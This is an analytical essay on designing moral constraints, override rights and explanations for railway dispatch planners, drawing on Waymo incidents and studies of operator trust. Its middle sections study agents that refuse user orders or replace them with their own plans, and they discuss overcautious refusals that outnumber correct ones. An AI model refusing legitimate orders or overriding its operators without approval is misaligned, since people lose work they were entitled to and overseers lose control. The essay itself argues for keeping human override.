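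The agents can't steer, brake or accelerate, and Waymo says in its reply to the senator that nobody can start driving a car remotely. As a partial exception, a specially trained agent can prompt a car that has stopped in a lane on a high-speed road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training. By contrast, Tesla's staff may take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and with a limit of 10 mph.

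These are the companies' own descriptions, and critics dispute how reassuring they are. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that the real question is whether the car and its remote assistant are safe together.

An incident in Austin in January 2026 supports this view. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, reports that a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff the message "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

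*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that every company had said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and finds that this incident casts doubt on the claim. The incident also shows how someone can override a constraint without intending to. The agent had no power to switch off the rule about school buses and did not try to. But the rule applied only if the bus had its signals on, and the agent's wrong answer led the car to treat that condition as unmet. A software check for unsafe proposals will not catch this error if it relies on the same answer.

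Suppose a railway's planner may hold an express train with failed air conditioning for no more than ten minutes, and only a supervisor can lift that limit. If any clerk can change the train's record to "air conditioning working", any clerk can lift the limit. The right to change a recorded fact should therefore be restricted as tightly as the right to override the constraint that depends on it. For facts that are most dangerous to get wrong, such as whether a track is clear, the planner should compare a person's answer with its own sensor readings and ask the person again if they disagree.

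### The closed freeway

Waymo's arrangement depends on the car detecting that it needs help. In November 2026, its cars twice failed to deal properly with people with authority over the road.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers hold back or slow the traffic behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that footage shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it.

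California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. The department found an "imminent hazard" to public safety because the cars had repeatedly entered work zones with workers and equipment present, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets, but its cars continued to run on ordinary streets.

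KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reported that the department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May. Potter adds that Waymo filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, and later resumed freeway service. The new restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the faults.

The car at the traffic break probably failed to recognise the patrol vehicles as an instruction, and there is no sign that it registered the instruction and overrode it. Either way, the officers had to use their own vehicle to make it comply. The remote staff were poorly placed to help because they respond to requests from the cars and do not watch them, and a car that treats a closed lane as open may have no reason to request help.

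A planner that takes orders needs a list of the people whose orders it should accept, and a way for each of them to contact it. On a railway, the list might include the signaller, the person in charge of a maintenance team, and the emergency services. A team could test each entry by having that person order a halt during a trial.

### When a planner should refuse

Some researchers think machines should be designed to refuse some orders, because the person giving an order may not know what the machine has detected, may be mistaken, or may be asking for something wrong. A guide dog that refuses to step into traffic serves its owner better than one that always obeys. The two aircraft might have missed each other if the Tupolev's controls had blocked the descent, which went against the TCAS instruction.

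Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, tested this idea in a simulation with no human operators. A rescue vehicle moves across a grid of 400 squares with five victims, each of whom can be saved only if it arrives within 45 units of time. The user orders it to rescue one particular victim. Some squares are hazardous, and entering them breaks a moral rule. The researchers ran five versions of the vehicle's software through the same 1,000 random scenarios. In one set of runs, breaking the rule cost no extra time:

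| Version | May leave the order to help others | Avoids hazards | Completed the ordered rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | 63% |
| Rule-following | No | Yes | 81% |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 51% |
| Dutiful | Only if the ordered rescue stays possible | Yes | 81% |

The dutiful version rescued 1.54 people on average, against 1.36 for the version that combined both principles without protecting the original order. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that commitment to the assigned task is a separate part of refusing orders well. That seems right, and it matters for railways, where other people plan around an order they expect the planner to carry out.

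The table also shows that refusal can prevent a rescue. The obedient version always completed the rescue it was sent on, while the rule-following version, which differed only in avoiding hazards, failed in about one case in five. In another set of runs, where each hazardous square took six units of time to enter instead of one, the rule-following version did better than the obedient one, with 81 per cent against 73, because it avoided the slow squares. Refusing helped when the rule reflected a delay that the simple order did not account for, and otherwise it hindered the rescue.

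The utilitarian version abandons its assigned victim for a less noble reason than its name suggests. It scores each situation as

100 × people rescued + 50 × people on board − 100 × deaths − hazard exposure − time.

Suppose a second victim is four moves away. Picking that person up adds 50 to the score and the trip subtracts 4, so the score rises by 46 and the vehicle diverts. The score covers events only up to the pickup, so if the first victim's time runs out later, that death does not count in the decision. A planner that refuses an order after looking only a few steps ahead can also ignore later harm, even though it appears to act on principle.

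The main objection to these proposals is that when a vehicle wrongly refuses to move, nobody may be able to override it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stayed put at the scene of a shooting while bystanders pleaded with it to move. A police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, got in after about 30 seconds, and needed nearly another minute to switch off the automation and drive it to a nearby garage. The episode lasted less than three minutes, according to Waymo. The officer could take over because this car at least had a driver's seat. The car did not stay put because of a moral constraint, but the officer would have faced the same problem if it had.

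Wrong refusals could also be much more common than right ones, even with good software. Suppose one order in a thousand is dangerous, and the planner refuses 99 per cent of the dangerous orders but also 1 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it would refuse 99 dangerous ones and 999 safe ones, so about nine refusals in ten would be mistakes. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever dangerous orders are rare. If the operator can lift a refusal after a second look, correcting each mistake takes a few seconds. If the refusal is final, each mistake could strand a train. However, an operator who finds that nine refusals in ten are mistakes may start lifting them without checking.

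How much this matters depends on what happens after the refusal. A planner can decline an order but leave the operator free to carry it out by other means, or it can block those means too. The vehicles in the simulation went further and replaced the order with their own plan without anyone's approval. For a railway planner, the safest of these options is to decline and let the operator take over. If the signaller orders the hot express into a station that the planner has recorded as closed, the planner should show the reason for refusing and let the signaller set the route by hand. The signaller may know that staff have just reopened the station, and the interlocking still prevents a conflicting route.

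A machine's refusal should be final only under conditions like those at Überlingen, where only seconds remain, the harm is irreversible, and the machine has information the person lacks. On the railway, the interlocking already has the power to block conflicting train movements, and it has a much longer record of reliability than any planner. A planner that recommends train orders doesn't need the same power.

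### Assigning the rights

The assignments below follow from these cases and from considerations of time, reversibility and information. A railway can use them as a starting point for its own safety assessment, but local law may require stricter assignments.

| Constraint | Override right | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No conflicting train movements while the interlocking works | None | A mistake can kill, and the interlocking may detect a train the operator has forgotten |
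| No passing a red signal when the equipment seems faulty | Approval by a second person who checks separate evidence | Trains are safe while they wait, and one person can mistake a real obstruction for a fault |
| No train into a section where a maintenance team is working | None until the person in charge of the team confirms that everyone is clear | That person has the best information, and the harm is irreversible |
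| Legal priority for passenger trains | Approval; in an emergency, a recorded reason | Most disputes about train order allow time for a call, but emergencies do not |
| Limit on holding a train without air conditioning | Recorded reason, with an immediate alert to a supervisor | Waiting for approval can itself make passengers ill, and the dispatcher can speak to the driver |
| Fairness between train companies | Recorded reason | The railway can correct the balance later, and companies can inspect the record |
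| Usual platform and similar preferences | Free override | Mistakes are cheap, and the operator often knows more about the day |
| Facts that switch a constraint on or off | The same right as the constraint itself | A false entry has the same effect as an override |

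## Explaining a constrained plan to the operator

A constraint can make a sound plan look like a mistake. At the junction, when freight delay counted double, the planner sent the freight train first until a rule against holding hot trains for long reversed the order. A dispatcher who has not heard that the express has lost its air conditioning sees on the screen only a punctual freight train held at a red signal for a late express. The dispatcher may reject the plan or, if odd-looking plans have had good reasons before, accept it without checking, even when the planner has the wrong data.

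Researchers have tested several ways of presenting a planner's advice to professional air traffic controllers and grid operators, but those planners did not follow explicit moral principles. Krarup and colleagues tested explanations of moral principles, but on lay people. Applying either kind of result to a railway control room therefore relies on argument rather than direct evidence.

### What the screen can show

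For the hot express, the planner could explain itself in any of these ways.

| Explanation | What the dispatcher might read | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Name the constraint | "Express first: its air conditioning has failed, and the limit for holding it is five minutes" | Leaves out what the rule costs |
| Show the plan without it | "Without this limit: freight train first, express held for eight minutes" | Can miss constraints that overlap |
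| Answer "why this and not that?" | "Freight train first would hold the express three minutes over the limit" | The dispatcher needs time to ask |
| Offer several options | Both orders, with the delay and the longest wait for each | Takes longest to read |

Before the planner can name the constraint behind a plan, it has to identify which one is binding. A constraint is binding if the plan would change without it, so the obvious test is to remove each constraint in turn and run the planner again. This fails when two constraints forbid the same plan. Suppose a maintenance team has also blocked the freight line beyond the junction until 10:12, and the freight train would get there at 10:10 if it went first. Removing only the heat rule or only the blockage leaves the order unchanged because the other still applies, so the software would report that neither matters.

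Krarup and colleagues distinguish between what is enough to forbid a plan and what must change to permit it. If a plan contains two morally bad actions, either one is enough to forbid it, but both must be removed to make it permissible, so the software can report the pair. A dispatcher who asks why the freight train can't go first should likewise see the heat rule and the blockage together. Otherwise they may get permission to override one, only to find that the other still prevents the train from going first.

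### The conductor's question

Krarup and colleagues designed a procedure that lets the operator ask about an alternative. They illustrate it with their railway trolley problem, in which a conductor is at the lever. The planner follows the do-no-harm principle and recommends leaving the lever alone, but the conductor does not understand why it would let five people die.

1. The conductor asks why the system refrained from pulling the lever, rather than pulling it, and chooses the principle that the answer should use, here do-no-harm.
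2. The software turns the question into a constraint. The new plan must include pulling the lever and must satisfy the principle.
3. The planner looks for such a plan. None exists, so the software drops the principle and searches again, to have something to compare.
4. Another part of the software finds the reason for each verdict. Refraining is permissible because it does not cause the five deaths, and pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the one.
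5. The software puts both plans, verdicts and reasons into a few sentences.
6. The conductor either stops there or asks another question.

An operator can ask why a plan includes an action, leaves one out, or puts one before another. Questions about order suit dispatching well, since a dispatcher would want to know, for example, why the express goes before the freight train.

The conductor in the example is still unhappy and asks the same question under the utilitarian principle. The software's answer is that pulling the lever is permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one. The conductor agrees and decides to pull it. Krarup and colleagues describe this as a way for users to find a plan that meets their moral standards. In a control room, the conductor would be overriding a constraint through the help screen by asking until some principle allowed the preferred action.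 A dispatcher should be free to explore any principle, but acting on the answer should require the same authorization as any other override of that constraint.

The software's second answer is also lopsided. It says that refraining is permissible under do-no-harm and that pulling is permissible under utilitarianism, but omits that do-no-harm forbids pulling and utilitarianism forbids refraining. As a result, the two plans look equally acceptable. Judging both plans by both principles would take only four short verdicts and would show the conductor where the principles disagree.

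### 245 people and a second dilemma

Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online to test whether such explanations help people understand a principle. They analysed the answers of 245, after dropping anyone who took less than three minutes or more than thirty. Participants read the trolley problem and a robot's judgment of it, with a reason based on one of the three principles. Some also read the robot's judgment of the alternative, which makes the explanation contrastive. The three principles and two forms of explanation made six conditions.

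Participants then read the bridge version of the problem. Setting aside their own views, they rated how likely the robot was to call pushing ethical, refraining ethical, both or neither.

Their predictions depended strongly on which principle the explanation had used (F(6,944) = 33.45, p below 0.0001, so chance is a very unlikely cause). The people who read deontological explanations and those who read utilitarian ones had all learned that the robot permits pulling the lever. If they had only carried that verdict over, both groups would have expected it to permit pushing the man. But the deontological group thought this much less likely than the utilitarian group did, so they must have used the reason as well as the verdict. Every group read some explanation, so the study can't show how well people would have predicted from the verdict alone.

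Contrastive explanations were not significantly better. The result closest to significance was in the do-no-harm group, where people who had read about the alternative were somewhat more likely to expect the robot to permit refraining (p = 0.065). Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may make the comparison themselves. This is easy when there is one lever, but a dispatcher with twenty trains can't work out the alternative plan unaided, so contrastive explanations may help more on a railway than they did in this study.

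The participants read a fixed text and could not ask questions, so the study did not test the six-step procedure. It also measured understanding among lay people, not reliance among railway staff. A dispatcher may understand why the planner is holding the freight train and still reject the plan, or may accept it without reading the reason.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Operators also compare a plan with what they would have done themselves. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis, describes an experiment with Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst that separates the effect of this comparison from that of the advice's quality.

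Sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland, three of them finishing their training, first resolved conflicts between aircraft by hand in short simulations. A few weeks later they handled the same traffic again, but with advice. The researchers had rotated the map and renamed the waypoints so that nobody would recognise the traffic. Half the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and half replayed a colleague's different solution, which also worked. The controllers believed the advice came from automation, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece.

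They accepted 75.0 per cent of the advice that matched their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of the advice that didn't. They also responded about a second faster to the matching advice. Yet they rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, gives the figure as 61.)

All the advice was safe, but these rejections are not clear cases of under-reliance, because a controller could replace a rejected solution with another that worked just as well. The experiment does show that professionals reject safe advice partly because they would have done the job differently. A planner that obeys an unfamiliar constraint will often produce advice that differs from what the operator would have done.

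The controllers accepted advice more often when traffic was heavy (74.6 per cent) than when it was light (57.0 per cent). Westin suggests that time pressure may have kept them from evaluating the advice fully. If so, operators will probably give an explanation the least attention when they are busiest, and a dispatcher with six late trains may read only one line of it.

A prejudice against machines may explain the rejected replays. To test for this "source bias", the team gave five experienced Swedish controllers advice labelled as coming either from another controller or from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, so the label made no visible difference to their decisions. In a questionnaire afterwards, they slightly preferred the human adviser and thought the human's solutions were safer and more like their own, although both advisers' solutions were identical.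 With only five participants, the study could not rule out a bias.

Two of the five also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. An acceptance in a planner's log therefore does not show that the operator agreed with the plan or that the explanation persuaded them.

### Fitting the planner to the operator's habits

Another possible reason is that controllers do not always solve the same problem the same way. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, gave 14 Swedish controllers and trainees the same conflict four times, disguised. Whether they were consistent depended on how the researchers described the solutions. Seven always steered their chosen aircraft behind the other one, four always steered it in front, and three did each twice. Far fewer always turned the same aircraft in the same direction.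 A planner that copied a controller's last left turn could therefore miss the controller's preference for passing behind or in front.

Westin and colleagues propose that new software should at first plan much as each operator does, then depart from the operator's habits as trust develops, until it is teaching the operator better solutions. This might well make the software easier to introduce. But matching an operator's habits builds trust whether or not the advice is good, which is an ethical concern raised in Westin's thesis. An operator who has learned to accept familiar plans may go on accepting them as they change, so the railway should tell operators about each change. Personalised plans also make handovers harder, because the next dispatcher has to understand plans made to suit someone else.

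The planner should follow the dispatcher's preferences only when choosing among plans that satisfy every hard constraint and are about equally good on the published aims, such as plans that use different but equally suitable platforms. If a dispatcher has always let punctual freight trains go ahead of late expresses, a planner that copied this habit everywhere would hold an urgent express.

### More detail on the display

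If the planner can't always match what the operator would do, showing more of its reasoning might help. Experiments with air traffic controllers suggest that this improves understanding of a plan more reliably than acceptance of it.

Westin and colleagues gave nine trainee controllers two versions of a display that marks the headings and speeds an aircraft can safely take. One showed the safe headings only at the aircraft's current speed, while the other showed them at every speed it could fly. The trainees found the fuller display more cluttered but said it made the reasons for a solution much easier to understand. They accepted the software's advice equally often with both displays. The study was a fairly weak test of explanation because the fuller display showed which solutions were available, but not why the software had picked one.

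*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test with about 35 working controllers in two European countries. A machine-learning system gave advice based on the individual controller's habits, the group's average, or what the system calculated as optimal. The display showed a simple line, a diagram, or a diagram with text. Controllers responded better to advice that left about as much space between aircraft as they themselves preferred. The extra detail had no overall effect, but it helped controllers compare the advice with their own preference, so it could also lower acceptance when the two differed.

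Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that transparency is not required as long as the system is "doing the right thing", which in their scheme means matching the controller's preferences. An operator who prefers a bad plan would therefore get no warning from a system that agreed. More usefully, they advise saving explanations for cases where the system and the person disagree, and letting the person decide how much to see. They also note that controllers short of time generally want any workable solution, without having to dig through layers of information.

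Lower acceptance of a plan is not a failure if the operator has spotted a fault in it. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) begins to show how operators can spot such faults. British air traffic controllers commented aloud as they watched two programs run a simulated sector. For each aircraft, the display marked as "relevant" the other aircraft that limited what the program could do with it.

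The rule-based program, Hawk, marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. They could identify the error because the display gave a reason in terms they use. The other program, Falcon, also showed its complete plan for every aircraft involved, which they valued but found "a lot to interpret".

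These findings are preliminary, and the study did not measure reliance because the controllers only watched. Procter and colleagues found that seeing the reasons helped controllers decide whether to trust a program but did not guarantee trust. Their trust also depended on whether the program controlled traffic to a professional standard. For a railway, the equivalent of relevant aircraft would be a short list of the trains and blocked sections that determined the recommendation.

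More detailed explanations are useful after the event. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a timeline that replays each conflict and shows how the software classified it, which strategy it chose and how the plans changed. The developers intend it for instructors and controllers reviewing a finished exercise, and argue that showing this much detail during routine work would be a needless burden.

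### Options for the Dutch grid

A planner can also offer several plans instead of recommending one. GridOptions, software used by TenneT, the company that runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, gives operators a table of plans to compare. Each plan aims to prevent overloaded lines the next day by changing the connections inside substations. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covered nine substations.

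Some of the software's constraints are hard, such as the rule that no plan may open more than three couplers, the switches that join the parts of a substation. Within those limits, operators want low loads on the lines, both in normal running and after any single failure, but they also want little switching and few open couplers. Nobody has to settle the trade-off in advance, because the software draws many random sets of weights for the aims and finds the best plans for each set. It then groups the plans by the substations they use and picks out the best in each group on each aim and on average. This leaves 20 to 30 plans for the day.

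The table shows the heaviest line load in each period of the day under each plan, with warnings in yellow and red, and how much switching each plan needs. It includes the plan that keeps all couplers closed, which operators prefer when it is safe. In one example, that plan left overloads in many hours, while an alternative cleared them in all but one period. An operator interested in a plan can open its detailed loads and the substation drawings.

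An operator has to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it, so twenty or more new plans every day would have been too many. TenneT therefore began with a fixed shortlist of plans. The software recalculates their effects each day, and the developers replace plans less often, perhaps monthly, after going through the new ones with the operators.

Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, say that showing operators evidence for and against several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible because an operator who has to compare plans can't simply press "accept", but the evaluation of GridOptions did not test it. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied all eight senior operators who used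 the software. All eight completed small tasks, with four of the operators needing no help, and their trust averaged 69 out of 100. Three operators also rated its usability, at 92 out of 100, but the researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent performance on the tasks. The software never offered the operators a poor set of options, and Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing this in future.

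Giving the operator several options does little to protect against bad data. Every option in the table depends on the same forecast and the same model of the grid, so an error in either can make them all wrong. If a railway's planner has a freight train in the wrong place, a dispatcher may compare five plans carefully, but all five will contain that error.

A menu also hides the plans that the constraints exclude. The dispatcher sees three permitted plans and wonders why the obvious fourth is missing. The screen should also list that fourth plan, clearly marked as forbidden, with the rule that forbids it.

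The options shown to a railway dispatcher should differ only in matters the dispatcher has authority to decide. If each dispatcher could choose a different balance between delay and fairness, the train companies would face a different policy on every shift, whatever the published rules said. Time also limits the options. TenneT accepts about an hour of computing because its operators do this analysis the evening before. A railway could prepare options in the same way for a forecast heatwave, but a dispatcher with two trains approaching a junction can probably compare only two or three options.

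### Explaining only when the constraint matters

Cocchioni and colleagues' advice to explain disagreements is easier to follow with a constrained planner than with most software. The planner can't know what the dispatcher would have chosen, but the comparison that separates a fairness choice from an error works for moral rules too. If removing the rules leaves the plan unchanged, a line naming the relevant trains may be enough. Otherwise the dispatcher will probably want a reason, and could see something like this:

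- Express first. Air conditioning failed (driver's report, 9:41). Limit for holding it: five minutes.
- Freight train first would cut weighted delay by four minutes but hold the express for eight.
- Ask about another order.

The source and time of the report matter because an explanation can describe the planner's reasoning accurately and still rest on false information. Citing earlier research, Westin and colleagues warn that well-designed explanations can build trust while hiding the automation's errors. A dispatcher who has just read about overheated passengers may not wonder whether somebody repaired the air conditioning at the last station. If the screen shows that the report is twenty minutes old, they have a reason to call the driver. The Irish and Swedish experiments used only safe advice, so they can't show how often a good explanation would lead controllers to accept bad advice.

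Explaining only the differences doesn't help if nobody has entered the air conditioning failure into the planner, because the heat rule doesn't change the plan and no explanation appears. The dispatcher would then depend on the hot-day flag for trains whose air conditioning status is unknown.

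## Testing how constraints change trust and reliance

A rule that protects passengers from heat might lead dispatchers to trust a planner more and accept more of its recommendations. That would be an improvement only if they still caught its mistakes. A railway that adds such a rule therefore needs to know how often the rule leads dispatchers to accept bad recommendations, as well as how they rate the planner.

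The experiments closest to this question used lay people recruited online, and none compared the same planner with and without a moral constraint. Professionals have tried AI planning tools in simulators, but those trials examined workload and feasibility, not moral rules.

### Two hundred recommendations

The figures in this example are invented, but a railway could collect real ones in the same form. Dispatchers in a simulator receive 200 recommended plans, 160 of them right and 40 wrong. One group sees only the plans. A second group, equally skilled, sees the same plans with a line naming the moral constraint the planner follows.

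| | Constraint not shown | Constraint shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 152 of 160 | 156 of 160 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 16 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Acceptance overall | 84% | 90% |
| Under-reliance (right ones rejected) | 5% | 2.5% |
| Over-reliance (wrong ones accepted) | 40% | 60% |
| Correct outcomes | 176 | 172 |

With the extra line, operators accept four more good plans but also eight more bad ones, so the number of correct outcomes falls by four. A manager who looked only at acceptance would still conclude that the line had worked.

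That last row assumes that dispatchers replace every wrong recommendation they reject with a right decision, and every right one they reject with a wrong decision. Under pressure, they will not always find the right alternative. If they found it only half the time, the two groups would tie at 164 correct outcomes, and if they found it less often, showing the constraint would produce more correct outcomes. A test therefore has to record what operators do when they reject a recommendation.

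The result also depends on how often the planner is wrong. If only 10 of the 200 recommendations were wrong, and the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance stayed the same, showing the constraint would produce about three more correct outcomes than hiding it. Showing it produces more correct outcomes only when fewer than one recommendation in nine is wrong. A simulator test usually needs a higher error rate than that to measure anything, so its total of correct outcomes is a poor guide to ordinary service. It is better to report over-reliance and under-reliance separately and then consider the consequences of each. Rejecting a good plan may cause a delay of a few minutes, while accepting a bad one may leave passengers in a hot train.

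### Rescue drones and a football stadium

*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) compared how people treat an AI expert and a human expert when lives are at stake. The analysis covered 428 members of the general public, average age 26, who played a computer simulation for about half an hour.

Some participants flew a rescue drone. Toxic gas was spreading from a chemical factory, and the drone could deliver gas masks to only one place. Others had to shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reached a full football stadium, knowing that the wreckage might kill people on the ground. Each decision offered three options and a time limit of 30 seconds. In one rescue, for example, the options were

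- an 83 per cent chance of saving 34 people
- a 51 per cent chance of saving 87 people
- a 48 per cent chance of saving 92 people.

The first option is the most likely to succeed, but it saves 28 people on average, compared with 44 for each of the others. Reasonable people can disagree about which is best, and the researchers chose the problems that had divided people most in an earlier test.

The experiment had a two-by-two design. Every participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI expert, in random order. For some participants, both experts acted as advisers and recommended an option. For the rest, both acted as deciders and chose an option, which the participant could veto. The human and the AI gave equally good advice. Half of it favoured the option most likely to succeed, and half favoured the option with the best average result.

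Afterwards, participants rated both experts on a questionnaire that measures trust in someone's ability separately from trust in their morals. The effect size, d, is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| | Human expert | AI expert | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in ability | 5.15 | 5.66 | 0.52 |
| Moral trust | 5.00 | 4.46 | 0.30 |
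| Trust overall | 5.11 | 5.36 | 0.24 |

Participants could also mark a word as not fitting an expert at all. On average, they marked each moral word, such as "sincere", this way about 121 times for the AI and 45 times for the human. Many people apparently thought that the AI could not have morals to trust.

They followed its advice anyway, although the pattern is less clear than the study's summary suggests.

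| Decision | Followed the human | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 48% |
| Second | 51% | 45% |
| Third | 54% | 61% |
| Fourth | 57% | 62% |

The AI's lead is statistically significant in the third and fourth decisions, but the first two show no reliable difference. Averaged over all four, people followed the human 53 per cent of the time and the AI 54 per cent. Low moral trust does not seem to have stopped people from relying on the AI. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that reliance grew because neither expert had yet made a serious mistake. If the same happens to dispatchers, they will be used to accepting a planner's plans by the time it makes its first serious error.

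Whether the expert advised or decided made no significant difference to trust or reliance. This is weak evidence about automation that acts by itself, because the two arrangements were so similar. In both, the participant had to actively choose to depart from the expert's option, and the instructions said the participant was responsible for the outcome. British route-setting software sets a route unless the signaller acts first, which gives the signaller much less opportunity to veto it.

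Participants in the study also rated how morally responsible each party was for the harm done, on a scale from 1 to 7. The human expert scored 4.39 and the AI 2.64, a large difference (d = 1.0). The AI's programmer scored 3.69 and its seller 3.81. Participants held themselves equally responsible whichever expert they worked with. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a person who works with an AI but has little real say could become a scapegoat for its decisions. These ratings are lay people's opinions about blame in a game, and they do not show how an employer or a court would assign it.

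The main limitation for control rooms is that neither expert ever gave clearly bad advice, so the experiment provides no evidence about over-reliance. It also did not show participants a moral rule that the AI had to obey, so it compares two sources of advice rather than a constrained planner with an unconstrained one. The time pressure was realistic, but participants had only a short tutorial, whereas a dispatcher can use years of experience to judge a recommendation.

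### Advisers who maximise total benefit

The principle behind the advice may matter more than who gives it. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) tested this in four online studies with 2,604 people in Britain, again members of the public.

In the first study, 1,008 people read two moral dilemmas with advice from either human experts or AI systems. In some dilemmas, a person's death was the means of saving others. For example, people are hiding from soldiers in a cellar, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby to keep the soldiers from finding them. In other dilemmas, the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room full of hospital patients into a room with one person. The adviser recommended either serving the greater good or following the rule that killing is wrong, and gave a one-sentence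 reason.

People trusted the AI slightly less than the human who gave the same advice (a standardised effect of 0.12 in the first study and 0.29 in the second). They also said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice. If dispatchers expect their colleagues to feel the same way, they may protect themselves by rejecting a planner's moral recommendation, even when they agree with it.

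The kind of dilemma had a larger effect. People trusted the adviser who maximised total benefit less than the one who refused to kill when the death was a means, but more when it was a side effect, a swing of 0.58. Much of this swing came from whether participants agreed with the advice, since 70 per cent favoured the greater good in the side-effect dilemmas and only 42 per cent did in the others. After allowing for each person's own view, the researchers found a small preference for the adviser who refused to kill in both kinds of dilemma (0.09), while agreement with the advice had an effect of about 0.5.

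Train dispatching usually resembles the side-effect cases. Dispatchers hold the hot express to let another train go first, and the harm to its passengers is a side effect. These results therefore give little reason to expect dispatchers to distrust a planner just because it adds up benefits. They are more likely to distrust it when they disagree with its plan.

The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas that did not involve killing. In one, an engineer could spend a week building houses for strangers or keeping a lonely mother company after an operation. People again preferred the adviser who did not maximise total benefit, but this time the preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' agreement with the adviser. Participants expected the AI to favour the greater good and were more surprised when it didn't.

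### Trust in an adviser who never changes

The last two studies by Myers and Everett bear on the choice between hard and soft constraints. In the larger one, 377 people read about an armed man who has planted a bomb in a small company. He will call off the explosion if an employee, James, kills a colleague at random. Otherwise five other colleagues will die. Participants then read two variations, one in which the employee is a woman called Julie and one in which a thousand people will die. They saw four advisers:

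- one always said to kill the colleague
- one always said not to
- one said to do it only when a thousand lives were at stake
- one said to do it only when the employee was Julie.

Participants placed the most trust in the adviser that always refused and the least in the one that changed its answer for Julie. Almost half picked the adviser that always said to kill as the most likely to be an AI.

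Myers and Everett conclude that people trust consistent advisers more than those who change their minds, even for a good reason, but their comparisons only partly support this. Consistency clearly helped only the adviser who always refused to recommend killing. The adviser who always said to kill did not earn significantly more trust than the one whose advice depended on the number of lives at stake.

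A planner with a hard constraint behaves like the adviser who always refuses, and one with a soft constraint behaves like the adviser who gives way when enough is at stake. A railway might therefore get better questionnaire scores by making its heat rule absolute, but that would be a poor reason to do it, because an absolute rule can leave the dispatcher with no plan when both trains are hot. If the rule has a limit, telling dispatchers what it is can make the planner more predictable.

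All four studies measured people's ratings of an adviser, but none required them to act on its advice. Such ratings are a poor predictor of whether people follow an adviser.

### Bad advisers who still persuade

Everett and two other colleagues followed up this work in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), with experiments that measured changes of mind about everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, somebody has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300. Participants, again members of the British public, marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to generous.

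In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from the AI and others that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice, and the supposed author made no difference. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI and, when the advice was generous, as more trustworthy.

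The second experiment separated trust from reliance even more sharply. Its 490 participants first answered a dilemma, such as the laptop sale, and then asked a chatbot about problems of their own choosing. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give half of them useless answers. For example, it told one person whose teammates were not doing their share to try daily sessions of interpretive dance. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless advice −33 on average and the useful advice 38. Both groups then answered the first dilemma again with the same sensible-looking advice beside it. Their answers shifted by similar amounts, with no detectable difference between the groups.

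In the third experiment, 663 people received a selfish recommendation with good reasons, with absurd reasons (such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated) or with no reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons did. The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the advice, while absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away. Landes and colleagues infer that people check advice for obvious faults and defer to it if they find none. They had not predicted the backlash against absurd reasons, so that result needs repeating.

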